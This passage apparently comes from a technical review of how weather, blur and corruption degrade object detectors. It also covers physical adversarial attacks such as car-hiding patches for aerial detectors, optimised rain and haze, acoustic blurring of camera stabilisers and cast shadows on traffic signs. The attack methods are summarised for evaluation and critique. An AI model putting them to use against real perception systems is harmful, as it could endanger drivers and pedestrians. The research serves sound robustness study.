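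The drop in detection performance depends heavily on the type of corruption. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports results on COCO-C for a version of YOLO-World at each severity and for Grounding DINO at an unspecified severity. That severity was probably high, because Grounding DINO's average is only 0.206.

| Corruption | YOLO-World, severity 1 | YOLO-World, severity 3 | YOLO-World, severity 5 | Grounding DINO |
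|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.367 | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.441 |
| Fog | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.442 |
| Frost | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.325 |
| Snow | 0.273 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.275 |
| Contrast | 0.349 | 0.297 | 0.054 | 0.219 |
| Defocus blur | 0.326 | 0.220 | 0.088 | 0.168 |
| Motion blur | 0.302 | 0.146 | 0.052 | 0.136 |
| Zoom blur | 0.134 | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.067 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.290 | 0.137 | 0.010 | 0.137 |
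| Pixelation | 0.248 | 0.077 | 0.028 | 0.053 |

Blur, noise and pixelation degrade both detectors the most, and fog degrades them little. However, the severity levels are the benchmark's own design choices, so severity 5 fog and severity 5 noise are not physically equivalent. The contrast row shows how much this matters. Fog also lowers contrast, yet the strongest contrast corruption leaves YOLO-World detecting almost nothing, while the strongest fog hardly affects it.

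Much of the difference between detectors comes from the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Michaelis and colleagues found in 2019 that stronger backbones raised rPC on COCO-C, while more elaborate later stages mostly didn't. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the detector GLEE on pixelated COCO images. The version with a convolutional backbone kept 54% of its clean score, and the two with large transformer backbones kept 82% and 88%. YOLO-World's large version, also convolutional, kept 22%.

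*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which tested 61 detectors, also found that transformer backbones are more robust to corruption than convolutional ones, although the convolutional ConvNeXt-B came close. In *Differences in Detection* (2026), Gaussian noise of medium severity still strongly affected a detector with a backbone built for robustness, though the detector also found a few objects that it had missed in the clean images.

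Pathak and colleagues found that detectors also withstand corruption better when the objects in an image are large and few. Under pixelation, stop signs were among the easiest COCO classes to detect, perhaps because they tend to appear alone. Detection is harder in driving, where pedestrians and vehicles must be found while they are still far away and look small in the image.

### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

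The fog in COCO-C doesn't vary with distance, so a far-off car loses no more contrast than a near one. Koschmieder's formula would need distance measurements, which the photographs lack. Foggy Cityscapes applies the formula to street scenes with known distances. When Michaelis and colleagues tested their standard Faster R-CNN on it, the score fell from 0.364 in clear air to 0.302, 0.251 and 0.187 as visibility dropped to about 600, 300 and 150 metres, a loss of almost half in the densest fog.

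*SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a much larger effect. Its detectors almost completely failed on synthetic fog and motion blur that take account of the scene's geometry. This result needs some caution, because the distances in COCO photographs have to be estimated, and a poor estimate could produce unrealistic images. Still, the measured effect of fog can range from almost none to near-total failure depending on the type of synthetic fog used.

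*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared synthetic corruptions with real weather. It tested segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, all trained on clear Cityscapes images. It scored each model on Cityscapes images with synthetic corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores agree across models, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

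| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A model's score in synthetic fog explains only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog (the square of the 0.349 correlation). Its score in synthetic frost is a better predictor. The low correlation for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

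The overall correlation of 0.759 does not fully support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. A model that is better in clear weather will tend to score higher on both tests, so the scores would correlate even if the synthetic corruptions barely resembled real weather. Comparing how much each model loses relative to its own clean score would be a fairer test. A correlation also gives no estimate of how large the loss will be in real weather.

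In experiments with stylised training, Michaelis and colleagues trained versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, a large set of real driving videos, and tested them on real snow and darkness.

| Training images | Cityscapes-C (synthetic) | BDD100K, real snow | BDD100K, real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.122 | 0.236 | 0.215 |
| Stylised only | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.168 |
| Standard and stylised | 0.172 | 0.242 | 0.225 |

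Combined training scores highest on Cityscapes-C and also in real snow and darkness. Stylised-only training beats standard training on Cityscapes-C, but standard training does better in real snow and darkness, as it does on COCO-C. Combined training raised the score by 41% on Cityscapes-C but by only about 3% in real snow and 5% at night.

Synthetic corruptions may also be unreliable for judging which kind of weather degrades detection most. In COCO-C, fog degrades detection less than any other weather corruption except brightness. In DAWN, a set of 1,027 real traffic photographs taken in bad weather, fog produced the lowest score when Pathak and colleagues tested GLIP-T, another text-prompted detector. Without further training, GLIP-T scored 0.326 in fog, 0.385 in snow, 0.405 in rain and 0.498 in blowing sand.

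These four figures come from different scenes, and DAWN has no matching photographs in clear weather. The fog photographs may simply contain more distant vehicles. To measure how much fog itself degrades detection, researchers would need a matched control, just as they do when they measure a patch's effect.

Weather labels on real photographs are a poor guide to how badly the weather has degraded the image. The conditions rank in yet another order on BDD100K, where GLIP-T scored 0.466 on images labelled foggy, 0.437 on snowy ones and 0.434 on partly cloudy ones. Michaelis and colleagues also found almost no loss on the dataset's "rainy" images, and explain that many of them show a wet road but no falling rain.

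Darkness has a clearer effect. On BDD100K, the standard Faster R-CNN scored 0.300 by day and 0.215 at night. Bad conditions also occur together, while the 2019 benchmarks apply one corruption at a time. The 2025 review reports that a version of Grounding DINO fine-tuned on clear daytime driving images had an AP (at an IoU threshold of 0.5) of 0.708 on clear days, 0.566 on clear nights and 0.321 on rainy nights. Some of the rain in that test was computer-generated.

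Test sets of real images are often small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), in a review of earlier work, lists one called Foggy Driving with 101 images, only 33 of them finely annotated. On those 33, training with synthetic fog raised the AP for cars from 0.305 to 0.353. This is some evidence that synthetic fog helps with real fog, but a handful of images could change the result. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated driving dataset with three fog densities, advises checking any result against real measurements.

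### Lost information and unused information

If two detectors receive the same degraded images and one finds more objects, the images still contained information that the other failed to use. The difference between their scores is a lower limit on how much of the loss was avoidable.

In the densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, the standard Faster R-CNN's score fell from 0.364 in clear air to 0.187. The version trained with stylised copies scored 0.262 on the same foggy images, recovering 0.075, or about 42% of the loss. The two versions scored equally well in clear air, so the gain doesn't come from a generally better detector. At least two fifths of the loss therefore came from how the detector had learned to process images.

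Detectors fail to use some of the information that remains in pixelated images. *VLOD-TTA* describes methods that adjust a small number of a detector's parameters on each test image, without using labels. On pixelated COCO images, the best of these methods raised Grounding DINO's score from 0.053 to 0.259. On images with zoom blur, the best result was only 0.101, up from 0.067. Grounding DINO scores about 0.485 on clean images, so most of the loss from zoom blur remained. A better method might recover more, so these results can't show how much information is gone.

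Real photographs also contain information that detectors leave unused. Taylor and colleagues cite a method that trains YOLOv3 together with adjustable filters for fog, colour, tone and sharpness. It reached an mAP of 0.371 on RTTS, a set of photographs taken in real fog and haze, compared with 0.308 for YOLOv3 trained on the same data without the filters. The filters can't add information about the scene, but they can make the information already in the photograph easier for the detector to use.

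*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports that earlier studies got only limited gains from removing haze before detection, and generally better results from training the detector on bad-weather images. More training can also make detection in fog worse. When Pathak and colleagues retrained all of GLIP-T on BDD100K, its overall score on that dataset rose from 0.314 to 0.664, but its score in DAWN's fog fell from 0.326 to 0.316. Training only a small set of added parameters raised the DAWN fog score to 0.353.

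Sometimes the detector itself discards detail by shrinking the image before it looks for objects. YOLO-World normally shrinks its input to 640 by 640 pixels, while Cityscapes images measure 2,048 by 1,024. *VLOD-TTA* reports that raising the input size to 1,024 by 1,024 increased YOLO-World's mAP on clear Cityscapes images from 0.188 to 0.285. A small, distant car that fog has already faded has little detail to lose when the image is shrunk.

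A detector may also find an object but give it a score below the confidence threshold. Taylor and colleagues tested this with YOLOv8x, without retraining it, and aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects. With a single threshold for the whole DAWN dataset, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. Setting a separate threshold for each type of weather brought the miss rate below 20% for every type, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

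This remedy produced far more false alarms at night in BDD100K. With a threshold chosen on clear days, 28% to 36% of objects were missed, and lowering it enough to meet the target produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one. YOLOv8x had placed boxes on many of the objects missed at the original threshold, but their scores were barely distinguishable from those of background boxes.

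## Whether a physical attack still works in bad weather or blur

When a detector misses a patched stop sign in fog, either the patch or the fog may be responsible. To tell which, researchers need a matched control in the fog as well as in clear air, as these invented detection rates show.

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sign | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Patched sign | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Loss due to the patch | 0.75 | 0.45 |

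The patch has a smaller effect in fog than in clear air, even though the detector misses the patched sign slightly more often in fog (85% of frames, against 80%). Fog also makes the detector miss the plain sign more often, in 40% of frames instead of 5%. The patch therefore lowers the detection rate by 75 percentage points in clear air and 45 in fog.

The patch is almost as effective in fog as in clear air. It cuts the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.20 in clear air, a 79% reduction, and from 0.60 to 0.15 in fog, a 75% reduction. It adds fewer misses in fog mainly because the detector already misses 40% of plain signs there. An attacker would care about the total miss rate in fog, which is 85%. A perfect defence against patches would prevent misses on only 45% of signs in fog, and an engineer deciding whether to build one would need that figure.

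The change from 0.20 to 0.15 can't show whether the attack still works in fog unless the plain sign is also tested in fog. If the detector found the plain sign in only 15% of foggy frames too, the patch would have no effect in fog.

### Why blur can erase a patch but leave the object

In the standard fog formula, everything at the same distance loses the same share of its contrast, so a patch and the sign behind it fade equally. Blur removes fine detail first, and an optimised pattern usually has finer detail than the outline of the object it hides.

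Suppose a half-metre patch moves sideways at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 milliseconds. The patch moves 10 centimetres during the exposure. Its smear and its width in the image are:

$$
\text{smear}=\frac{1000\times 10\times 0.01}{20}=5\ \text{pixels},\qquad
\text{width}=\frac{1000\times 0.5}{20}=25\ \text{pixels}
$$

The effect on the pattern depends on its scale and direction. If brightness varies smoothly across the patch and repeats every p pixels, a smear of s pixels leaves this share of the contrast:

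$$
\left|\frac{\sin(\pi s/p)}{\pi s/p}\right|
$$

After horizontal blur, a pattern that repeats once across the whole patch keeps 94% of its contrast, one that repeats every 20 centimetres keeps 64%, and one that repeats every 10 centimetres disappears. Horizontal stripes keep all of their contrast because the blur averages along them.

The motion smear covers a fifth of the patch at any distance, because both shrink in the image at the same rate as the patch gets farther away. Fine detail disappears with distance even when nothing moves, because each pixel covers more of the patch, from 2 centimetres at 20 metres to 6 centimetres at 60 metres.

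Bagley and colleagues found that patches with fewer than about 1,000 flat-coloured regions had little effect. On a print half a metre square, 1,000 regions of equal size would each be about 1.6 centimetres across, slightly less than one pixel at 20 metres. Motion blur of five pixels would mix about six neighbouring regions. A patch that depends on such fine detail would probably fail at that distance even without motion.

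A sideways speed of 10 metres per second is a reasonable assumption for a vehicle crossing the camera's view, but driving straight ahead produces much less smear. If a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a sign 3 metres to one side of its path, the sign's image shifts by 0.75 pixels during the exposure when the sign is 20 metres ahead, and by 3 pixels at 10 metres. Motion blur should therefore weaken a patch on a crossing vehicle more than one on a roadside sign, at least by day. At night, a longer exposure lengthens the smear in proportion.

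A motion-blur test on toy-sized cars, done for a defence called ARMOR, fits this account. With the defence off, the detector's confidence in a car under attack rose from 0.01 to 0.11 when blur was added. Blur alone would normally lower confidence, so the rise suggests it damaged the attack. The attack still mostly worked, since 0.11 is below the threshold most systems would use.

### Patches on cars seen from above

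In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector in overhead images. They used two designs, an A0 sheet on the car's roof and three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car.

They optimised some patches with the usual EOT variations in size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. For others they also simulated rain, snow, fog, autumn leaves and changes in sunlight. They then pasted the patches onto test images, with and without simulated weather. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch lowered a car's objectness score.

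| Scene and position | Pattern | Without weather | With simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | Optimised without weather | 0.712 | 0.615 |
| Side street, roof | Optimised with weather | 0.602 | 0.558 |
| Side street, roof | Random | 0.290 | 0.303 |
| Side street, around the car | Optimised without weather | 0.814 | 0.706 |
| Side street, around the car | Random | 0.220 | 0.291 |
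| Car park, roof | Optimised without weather | 0.878 | 0.768 |
| Car park, roof | Optimised with weather | 0.856 | 0.693 |
| Car park, roof | Random | 0.513 | 0.294 |

The patches optimised without weather lost about 0.1 when the test images included it, but still removed well over half of the objectness score. Including weather in the optimisation made the patches weaker, even on images with weather. Du and colleagues found the same when they measured AP, and called the result a topic for future work.

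These scores don't fully separate the patch's effect from the weather's. The measure compares each patched car with the same car unpatched, but it is unclear from the definition whether the unpatched score comes from the clear image or the weathered one. If it comes from the clear image, the figures for simulated weather also include the harm the weather itself does to detection. Comparing the optimised roof patch with a random one provides a partial check. In weather, the optimised patch's advantage falls from 0.42 to 0.31 in the side street but rises from 0.37 to 0.47 in the car park.

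In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital test in the side street and reported the missing control, the detector's mAP on unpatched cars with and without weather. They also tried strips on only two sides of the car. The last two columns of this table give the share of the unpatched mAP that each patch removes. All the optimised patches in the table were trained without weather.

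| Patch | mAP, no weather | mAP, weather | Share removed, no weather | Share removed, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 0.342 | – | – |
| Roof, optimised | 0.060 | 0.071 | 89% | 79% |
| Roof, random | 0.200 | 0.165 | 64% | 52% |
| Around the car, optimised | 0.075 | 0.095 | 87% | 72% |
| Around the car, random | 0.273 | 0.180 | 51% | 47% |
| Two sides, optimised | 0.109 | 0.135 | 81% | 60% |
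| Two sides, random | 0.397 | 0.289 | 29% | 15% |

The detection loss caused by the optimised roof patch falls from 0.50 to 0.27 in bad weather, mainly because the detector finds fewer cars even without the patch. Relative to what the detector would find without it, the patch keeps most of its effect.

Weather makes plain cars much harder to detect, but it makes cars with optimised patches slightly easier to detect. It therefore seems to damage the optimised pattern more than the detector's view of the car. Cars with random patches don't become easier to detect, perhaps because those patches have no optimised pattern to damage.

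Much of the attack's effect doesn't depend on the optimised pattern. In images without weather, a randomly patterned sheet on the roof causes 72% as much mAP loss as the optimised sheet, presumably because it covers part of the car. The figure is 59% for the strips around the car and 37% for the strips on two sides. By this measure, the optimised pattern causes most of the loss only for the strips on two sides, though Woo and Lee attribute the drop in detection mainly to the optimised patterns.

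The test also simulates weather fairly crudely. For each image, the software picks one of seven options with equal probability: brighter, darker, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. It imitates fog by adding translucent white circles and then blurring the image, and rain by drawing streaks, blurring the image and cutting its lightness by 30%. Only three of the seven options imitate fog, rain or snow, so the averages don't measure how well a patch works in any one of them.

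### Whether it helps to optimise a patch for weather

Woo and Lee conclude, as Du and colleagues did, that including weather in the optimisation doesn't improve the attack, but their results depend on the measure. They compared patches trained with and without weather at three positions, testing each on images with and without weather. The patch trained without weather reduced objectness more in all six comparisons, but the patch trained with weather was stronger in all six when measured by mAP.

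On images with weather, the roof patch trained without weather lowers objectness by 64% and leaves an mAP of 0.071. The one trained with weather lowers objectness by only 54% but leaves a lower mAP, 0.064. A patch can do better on one measure and worse on the other because mAP depends on how correct boxes rank against wrong ones, while the objectness measure averages how far each car's score falls. An attacker who wants the detector to miss cars gains nothing if a car's score falls a lot but stays above the detection threshold, so objectness alone isn't enough to tell whether weather training helps.

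Random variation may also matter. Both papers give one figure per setting, and their figures differ even when the tests are nearly the same. For the roof patch trained with weather and tested without it, Du and colleagues report a reduction of 0.602 and Woo and Lee report 0.538. For random strips around the car in weather, the figures are 0.291 and 0.107. Some of the differences between training with and without weather are much smaller than these. For strips on two sides, the two training methods lower objectness by 66.5% and 67.4% on images without weather.

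In theory, a patch optimised for a mix of conditions should do best on that mix. Woo and Lee suggest that the weather effects pulled the pattern in inconsistent directions during optimisation and partly hid the patch, but they didn't test this explanation. Another possible cause is their darkening option, which multiplies lightness by a random factor between 0 and 1, so some training images are almost black. If the detector finds no car in such an image even without the patch, the image contributes little to the optimisation.

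Woo and Lee also took the patch that goes around the car and was trained with weather, and varied the weight of the smoothness term in its loss. The table shows how much each version lowers objectness.

| Smoothness weight | No weather | Weather | Change in weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.332 | 0.368 | +0.036 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.713 | −0.095 |
| 2.5 | 0.794 | 0.718 | −0.076 |
| 5.5 | 0.725 | 0.667 | −0.058 |
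| 20 | 0.535 | 0.563 | +0.027 |
| 40 | 0.472 | 0.532 | +0.060 |

From a smoothing weight of 1 upwards, smoother patches hold up better in weather, as expected if the blur in the rain and fog effects erases fine detail. But the patch with no smoothing also gains in weather, which doesn't fit that explanation. The gains may come from the weather itself lowering objectness, if the comparison uses unpatched cars in clear images. A very smooth patch is still a poor choice for an attacker, because at a weight of 40 the pattern is almost a single colour and is weaker in both conditions than the patches with weights of 1 to 5.5.

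### The printed patches met only sun and shade

Du and colleagues also printed their patches and filmed real cars from 40 metres up in a building above the side street and from a drone 60 metres above the car park. They varied the light but didn't film in rain, fog or snow. For each car, they divided the mean objectness score with the patch by the mean score in separate footage without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the score by three quarters.

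In the side street, the roof patch gave ratios of 0.20 to 0.34. On a parked grey car, the ratio was 0.251 in sun and 0.255 in shade, so the light made almost no difference. On a parked white car, it was 0.285 in sun and 0.197 in shade, so the attack worked somewhat better in shade.

The car park results varied more, with a ratio of 0.21 for a blue car in shade, 0.51 for a grey car in sun and 0.75 for a white car in sun. No car appears in both sun and shade, so the effect of light can't be separated from the effect of the car's colour. The white car in sun had a ratio of 0.285 in the side street but 0.746 in the car park, where the camera was higher and the patch was different. Any of these changes could explain why the attack was weaker in the car park.

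The strips around the car lowered objectness more than the roof patch when both were pasted into images, but less when both were printed and filmed in the side street, where their ratios were 0.43 and 0.75. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint disrupt strips on the ground, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car. Since pasted patches can rank differently from printed ones even in dry weather, digital tests may also not reliably predict which patch would work best in real rain.

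Woo and Lee reprint these measurements instead of filming new cars. The two papers therefore contain one physical experiment between them, and it doesn't include bad weather.

### Matched weather in PADetBench

*PADetBench* uses the CARLA driving simulator to give every attack a matched control. It renders the same scene with a clean object, random noise on the object and an attack pattern on the object, keeping the weather, sun and camera position fixed. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. The main experiments use 7,200 images per attack, one for each combination of three objects, ten weather settings, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations.

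It computes attack success as one minus the ratio of the detector's score under attack to its score on clean images:

$$
\text{ASR}=1-\frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}
$$

M is usually recall. For the invented stop sign, the formula gives 79% in clear air and 75% in fog. This is a good measure of attack survival because it compares detection with and without the attack in the same weather. However, it does not show how much the weather itself reduces detection. A success rate of 75% could mean that the attack lowers detection from 0.60 to 0.15, or from 0.04 to 0.01.

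Attacks on vehicles lowered a detector's average recall by up to about 50%, and attacks on pedestrians lowered it by less than 20%. These results pool all ten weather settings, so they show that some patterns work across a mix of conditions, but not how an attack's effect varies with the weather. An attack with a pooled success rate of 40% could work equally well in every setting, or work well in half of them and fail in the rest.

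Separate experiments varied one factor at a time, including weather, distance and viewing angle, with 100 images in each set. Changing the conditions could easily alter an attack's success. With 100 independent images and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a set this size can reveal large effects of weather but not small ones.

Many attacks also did worse in *PADetBench* than in the papers that introduced them. *PADetBench* gives two possible explanations, which are that its conditions are harder and that its detectors are newer than those in many of the earlier papers. The weaker results therefore don't by themselves show that realistic weather weakens attacks. Researchers would need to run the old detectors in the new conditions to separate the two effects.

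### The NIST stop-sign approaches

For a driver, the distance at which a detector finds a sign matters more than the detector's average score. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2026) tested whether detectors find a stop sign early enough for a car to stop. The study simulated a car approaching the sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) in CARLA and used five detectors trained on COCO: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR.

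They calculated the stopping distance, in metres, from the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the road's friction coefficient f:

$$
\text{stopping distance}=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250\,f}
$$

With a one-second reaction time, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (0.25). Vassilev and colleagues used 25.55 metres for every simulated scenario, including those with heavy rain. A sign that passes their test in the rain may therefore still be recognised too late for a car to stop on a wet road.

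At each distance, the study averaged the five detectors' stop-sign scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The detectors passed if this mean reached 0.75 by the stopping distance and stayed at least that high. The mean isn't a detection rate, because it would be 0.40 both if all five detectors scored the sign 0.40 and if two scored it 1.00 and three found nothing. The study therefore also reports the standard deviation, which is zero in the first case and about 0.49 in the second.

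The first set of experiments had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four scenes: an unobstructed sign and three arrangements of parked emergency vehicles. The second set had 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more objects. Fog and a low sun had more effect than the other weather settings.

Most of the added objects that the study calls "adversarial" are ordinary obstacles, including ambulances, a fire engine behind the sign, a tree, bushes, a pole and a pedestrian. Only graffiti, an adversarial patch and a low-resolution copy of that patch resemble physical attacks as defined here. The overall finding that "adversarial" conditions and bad weather together degrade detection is therefore mostly about obstruction.

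Vassilev and colleagues describe eight difficult scenarios in detail. The table gives these and an easy baseline.

| Sign | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Confidence above 0.75 from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, unobstructed | Clear day | Above 0.75 | Before 25.55 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Clear day | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Heavy rain, day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
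| Partly behind an ambulance | Heavy rain, night | Near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog, night | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Partly behind a tree | Heaviest rain, 57% fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered | Clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered | "Sun glare" | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered | 71% fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance scenarios show that weather can add little to the effect of an obstacle. The mean at the stopping distance is zero even on a clear day, and heavy daytime rain delays the point at which the mean passes 0.75 by only about 2 metres. At 48 km/h, a car covers 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time, so it would begin to brake only just before the sign on the clear day and after reaching it in the rain.

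### What the altered sign can and can't show

The mean confidence for the altered sign falls from 0.40 on a clear day to 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun. If only one detector found the sign, with the minimum score of 0.20, the mean would be 0.04, so 0.02 suggests that the detectors found no sign in most frames.

The altered sign may not carry an optimised patch, so this result doesn't show that an adversarial patch gets stronger in fog. Vassilev and colleagues say only that they changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. They list a patch among their conditions, but don't say that it is the alteration used in these scenarios, or that anyone optimised the alteration against the five detectors.

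The study also gives no result for an unaltered sign in 71% fog with the sun at the same height, so the reported numbers are not enough to determine how much the alteration lowered the score in fog. If the detectors had also scored the plain sign at 0.02 there, the alteration would have had no additional effect. A plain-sign score of 0.70 would mean that the alteration lowered the mean by 0.68, more than it could have on the clear day.

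The nearest case is the sign partly behind a tree, which scored 0.70 in very heavy rain and 57% fog. That fog is thinner and the obstacle is different, so the score doesn't establish that a plain sign would remain detectable in 71% fog. The first set of experiments included a plain sign in 67% fog, but the study shows that result as a curve for YOLOv8 alone, averaged over many other weather settings, so it doesn't establish this either.

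The result also depends on the distance chosen. The figure of 0.40 at the stopping distance on the clear day is one point on an uneven curve. The mean for the altered sign was about 0.65 between 44 and 35 metres, fell to 0.15 at 32 metres, rose to 0.70 at 23 metres and dropped to 0.42 at 17 metres before settling above 0.75 at about 8 metres. In fog, the mean stayed near zero for most of the approach but passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, slightly earlier than it settled above that level on the clear day. This may be because fog made the alteration less disruptive at close range, though a single simulated approach is weak evidence.

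The glare scenario is also hard to interpret because the simulator's sun is set 10 degrees below the horizon. Vassilev and colleagues call this setting intense glare here and night-time in other scenarios, so it is unclear how much direct sunlight reached the camera. Detection confidence at the stopping distance is the same as on the clear day, but this may not mean that glare had little effect.

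They acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and produces images less realistic than photographs. Its cameras also give fairly clear pictures at high speed, without the motion blur of a real camera, so the simulations leave out one of the main ways movement could weaken a patch.

Vassilev and colleagues checked their approach with two drives in a real car, each with a person partly blocking the stop sign. At 10 miles per hour, mean confidence was above 0.75 from about 28 to 12 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres. At 25 miles per hour, mean confidence was near zero until the car was 19 metres away, which was the stopping distance at that speed, and didn't pass 0.75 until about 13 metres. These drives confirm that detection can be late or unstable outside the simulator. Neither drive included an altered sign, so they provide no evidence on whether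 an attack still works in bad weather.

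## When weather, light or blur is chosen by an attacker

In the tests described so far, an attacker designs a pattern and the weather then acts on it. Some researchers instead write programs that add rain, haze or blur to a photograph and adjust the effect until a model makes a mistake. The result can look natural, but it isn't natural degradation as defined here, because the program chose it to fool a particular model. Many of these attacks aren't physical either, since they exist only in edited images.

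### Optimised blur, rain and haze

The search resembles patch optimisation, but the program changes the settings of a weather or blur formula instead of printed pixels. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to motion blur. The program separates the main object from the background, shifts each in small steps along a straight line and averages the shifted copies, much as a camera adds up light while its shutter is open. It then adjusts the shifts and the weight of each copy to increase a classifier's error.

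This blur fooled the classifier Inception v3 on 65.6% of 1,000 photographs, compared with 34.7% for Gaussian blur, which spreads each pixel equally in all directions. Motion blur of the same length in a random direction would have been a better control.

A real camera can't choose a weight for each copy. For a more realistic test, Guo and colleagues gave all copies equal weight and moved the camera in the AirSim simulator while it photographed parked cars. The blurred pictures fooled Inception v3 in 85.3% of cases but three other classifiers in only 10% to 15%. Blur heavy enough to make the cars unrecognisable should have fooled all four, so this is rough evidence that the cars were still recognisable. With freely chosen weights, the edited images had fooled the other three in 83% to 90% of cases, so most of the transfer between models depended on weights that a real camera can't produce.

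Guo and colleagues also moved a mobile phone by hand while photographing a cup, and Inception v3 misclassified the resulting photo. An attacker can rarely hold the target's camera, but *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Ji and colleagues that blurs the picture by aiming sound at the motion sensor of the camera's image stabiliser.

In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) generated rain by stretching random dots into streaks and adjusting their intensity, direction and brightness. They also ran a control that most of these studies lack, using ordinary synthetic rain whose streaks cover the same area. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each classifier. The search for adversarial rain used only Inception v3.

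| Classifier | Sparse rain, ordinary | Sparse rain, optimised | Dense rain, ordinary | Dense rain, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 39.3 | 81.5 | 45.5 | 98.6 |
| Inception v4 | 38.5 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 54.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 36.4 | 41.8 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Xception | 38.8 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 62.5 |

Optimising the rain adds 42 to 53 percentage points on Inception v3 but only 5 to 19 on the other models. Some of the gain may come from brighter streaks, because the control matched the streaks' area but not their brightness.

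Zhai and colleagues also attacked detectors. Rain optimised against one version of Faster R-CNN cut its mAP from 0.438 to 0.022 on COCO and from 0.746 to 0.056 on KITTI, a set of driving images. The mAP of a version with a different backbone fell from 0.568 to 0.197 on COCO. They didn't repeat the ordinary-rain control for detection, so these figures combine the harm from any rain with the added harm from optimising it.

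They then imitated the optimised rain with a watering can and an electric fan, and the falling water fooled Faster R-CNN. They could adjust the amount and direction of the water but not the brightness of the streaks. They give no success rate for this demonstration and describe no comparison with water sprayed at random.

Haze fools image classifiers far more often when an attacker can vary it across the image. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, used the standard fog formula and searched for the brightness and density of haze that would fool four classifiers. The search succeeded on only 3% to 9% of ImageNet photographs when each value had to be uniform across the image, but on 96% to almost 100% when both could vary smoothly from place to place. Uniform haze gives the search two numbers to adjust, while varying haze gives it about 100,000 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, before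 smoothing. Someone with a smoke machine might roughly produce uniform haze, but nobody could shape the varying haze for one camera's view. Gao and colleagues tested only edited images.

Fog attacks on satellite and aerial images have the same limitation. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) optimised a cloudy pattern, blended it into images and reported a black-box transfer rate of up to 83.74% between classifiers. They attribute this rate to the pattern's coarse structure, which affects features that many models share. They call the fog physically plausible, but they add it after the camera has taken the image. They also describe earlier work by Tang and colleagues, who attacked aerial object detectors with simulated snow, fog, shadows and sun flares.

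### Shadows, projectors and devices on the lens

Light is easier to control than weather. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a triangular shadow, so their program had to choose only the positions of three corners. The program tried a group of triangles and repeatedly moved each towards the best ones found so far, using only the classifier's confidence scores. With shadows of average darkness, it fooled a classifier of US signs in 98.23% of cases, after about 90 queries on average, and one of German signs in 90.47%, after about 130.

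Zhong and colleagues then used cardboard to cast a shadow on a real 25 mph sign and filmed it as the camera approached. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames, usually as 35 mph. But they drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the experiment didn't test detection. They also report no results for the sign without a shadow or with a shadow in a random position. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends the attack to Street View photographs and also targets a classifier.

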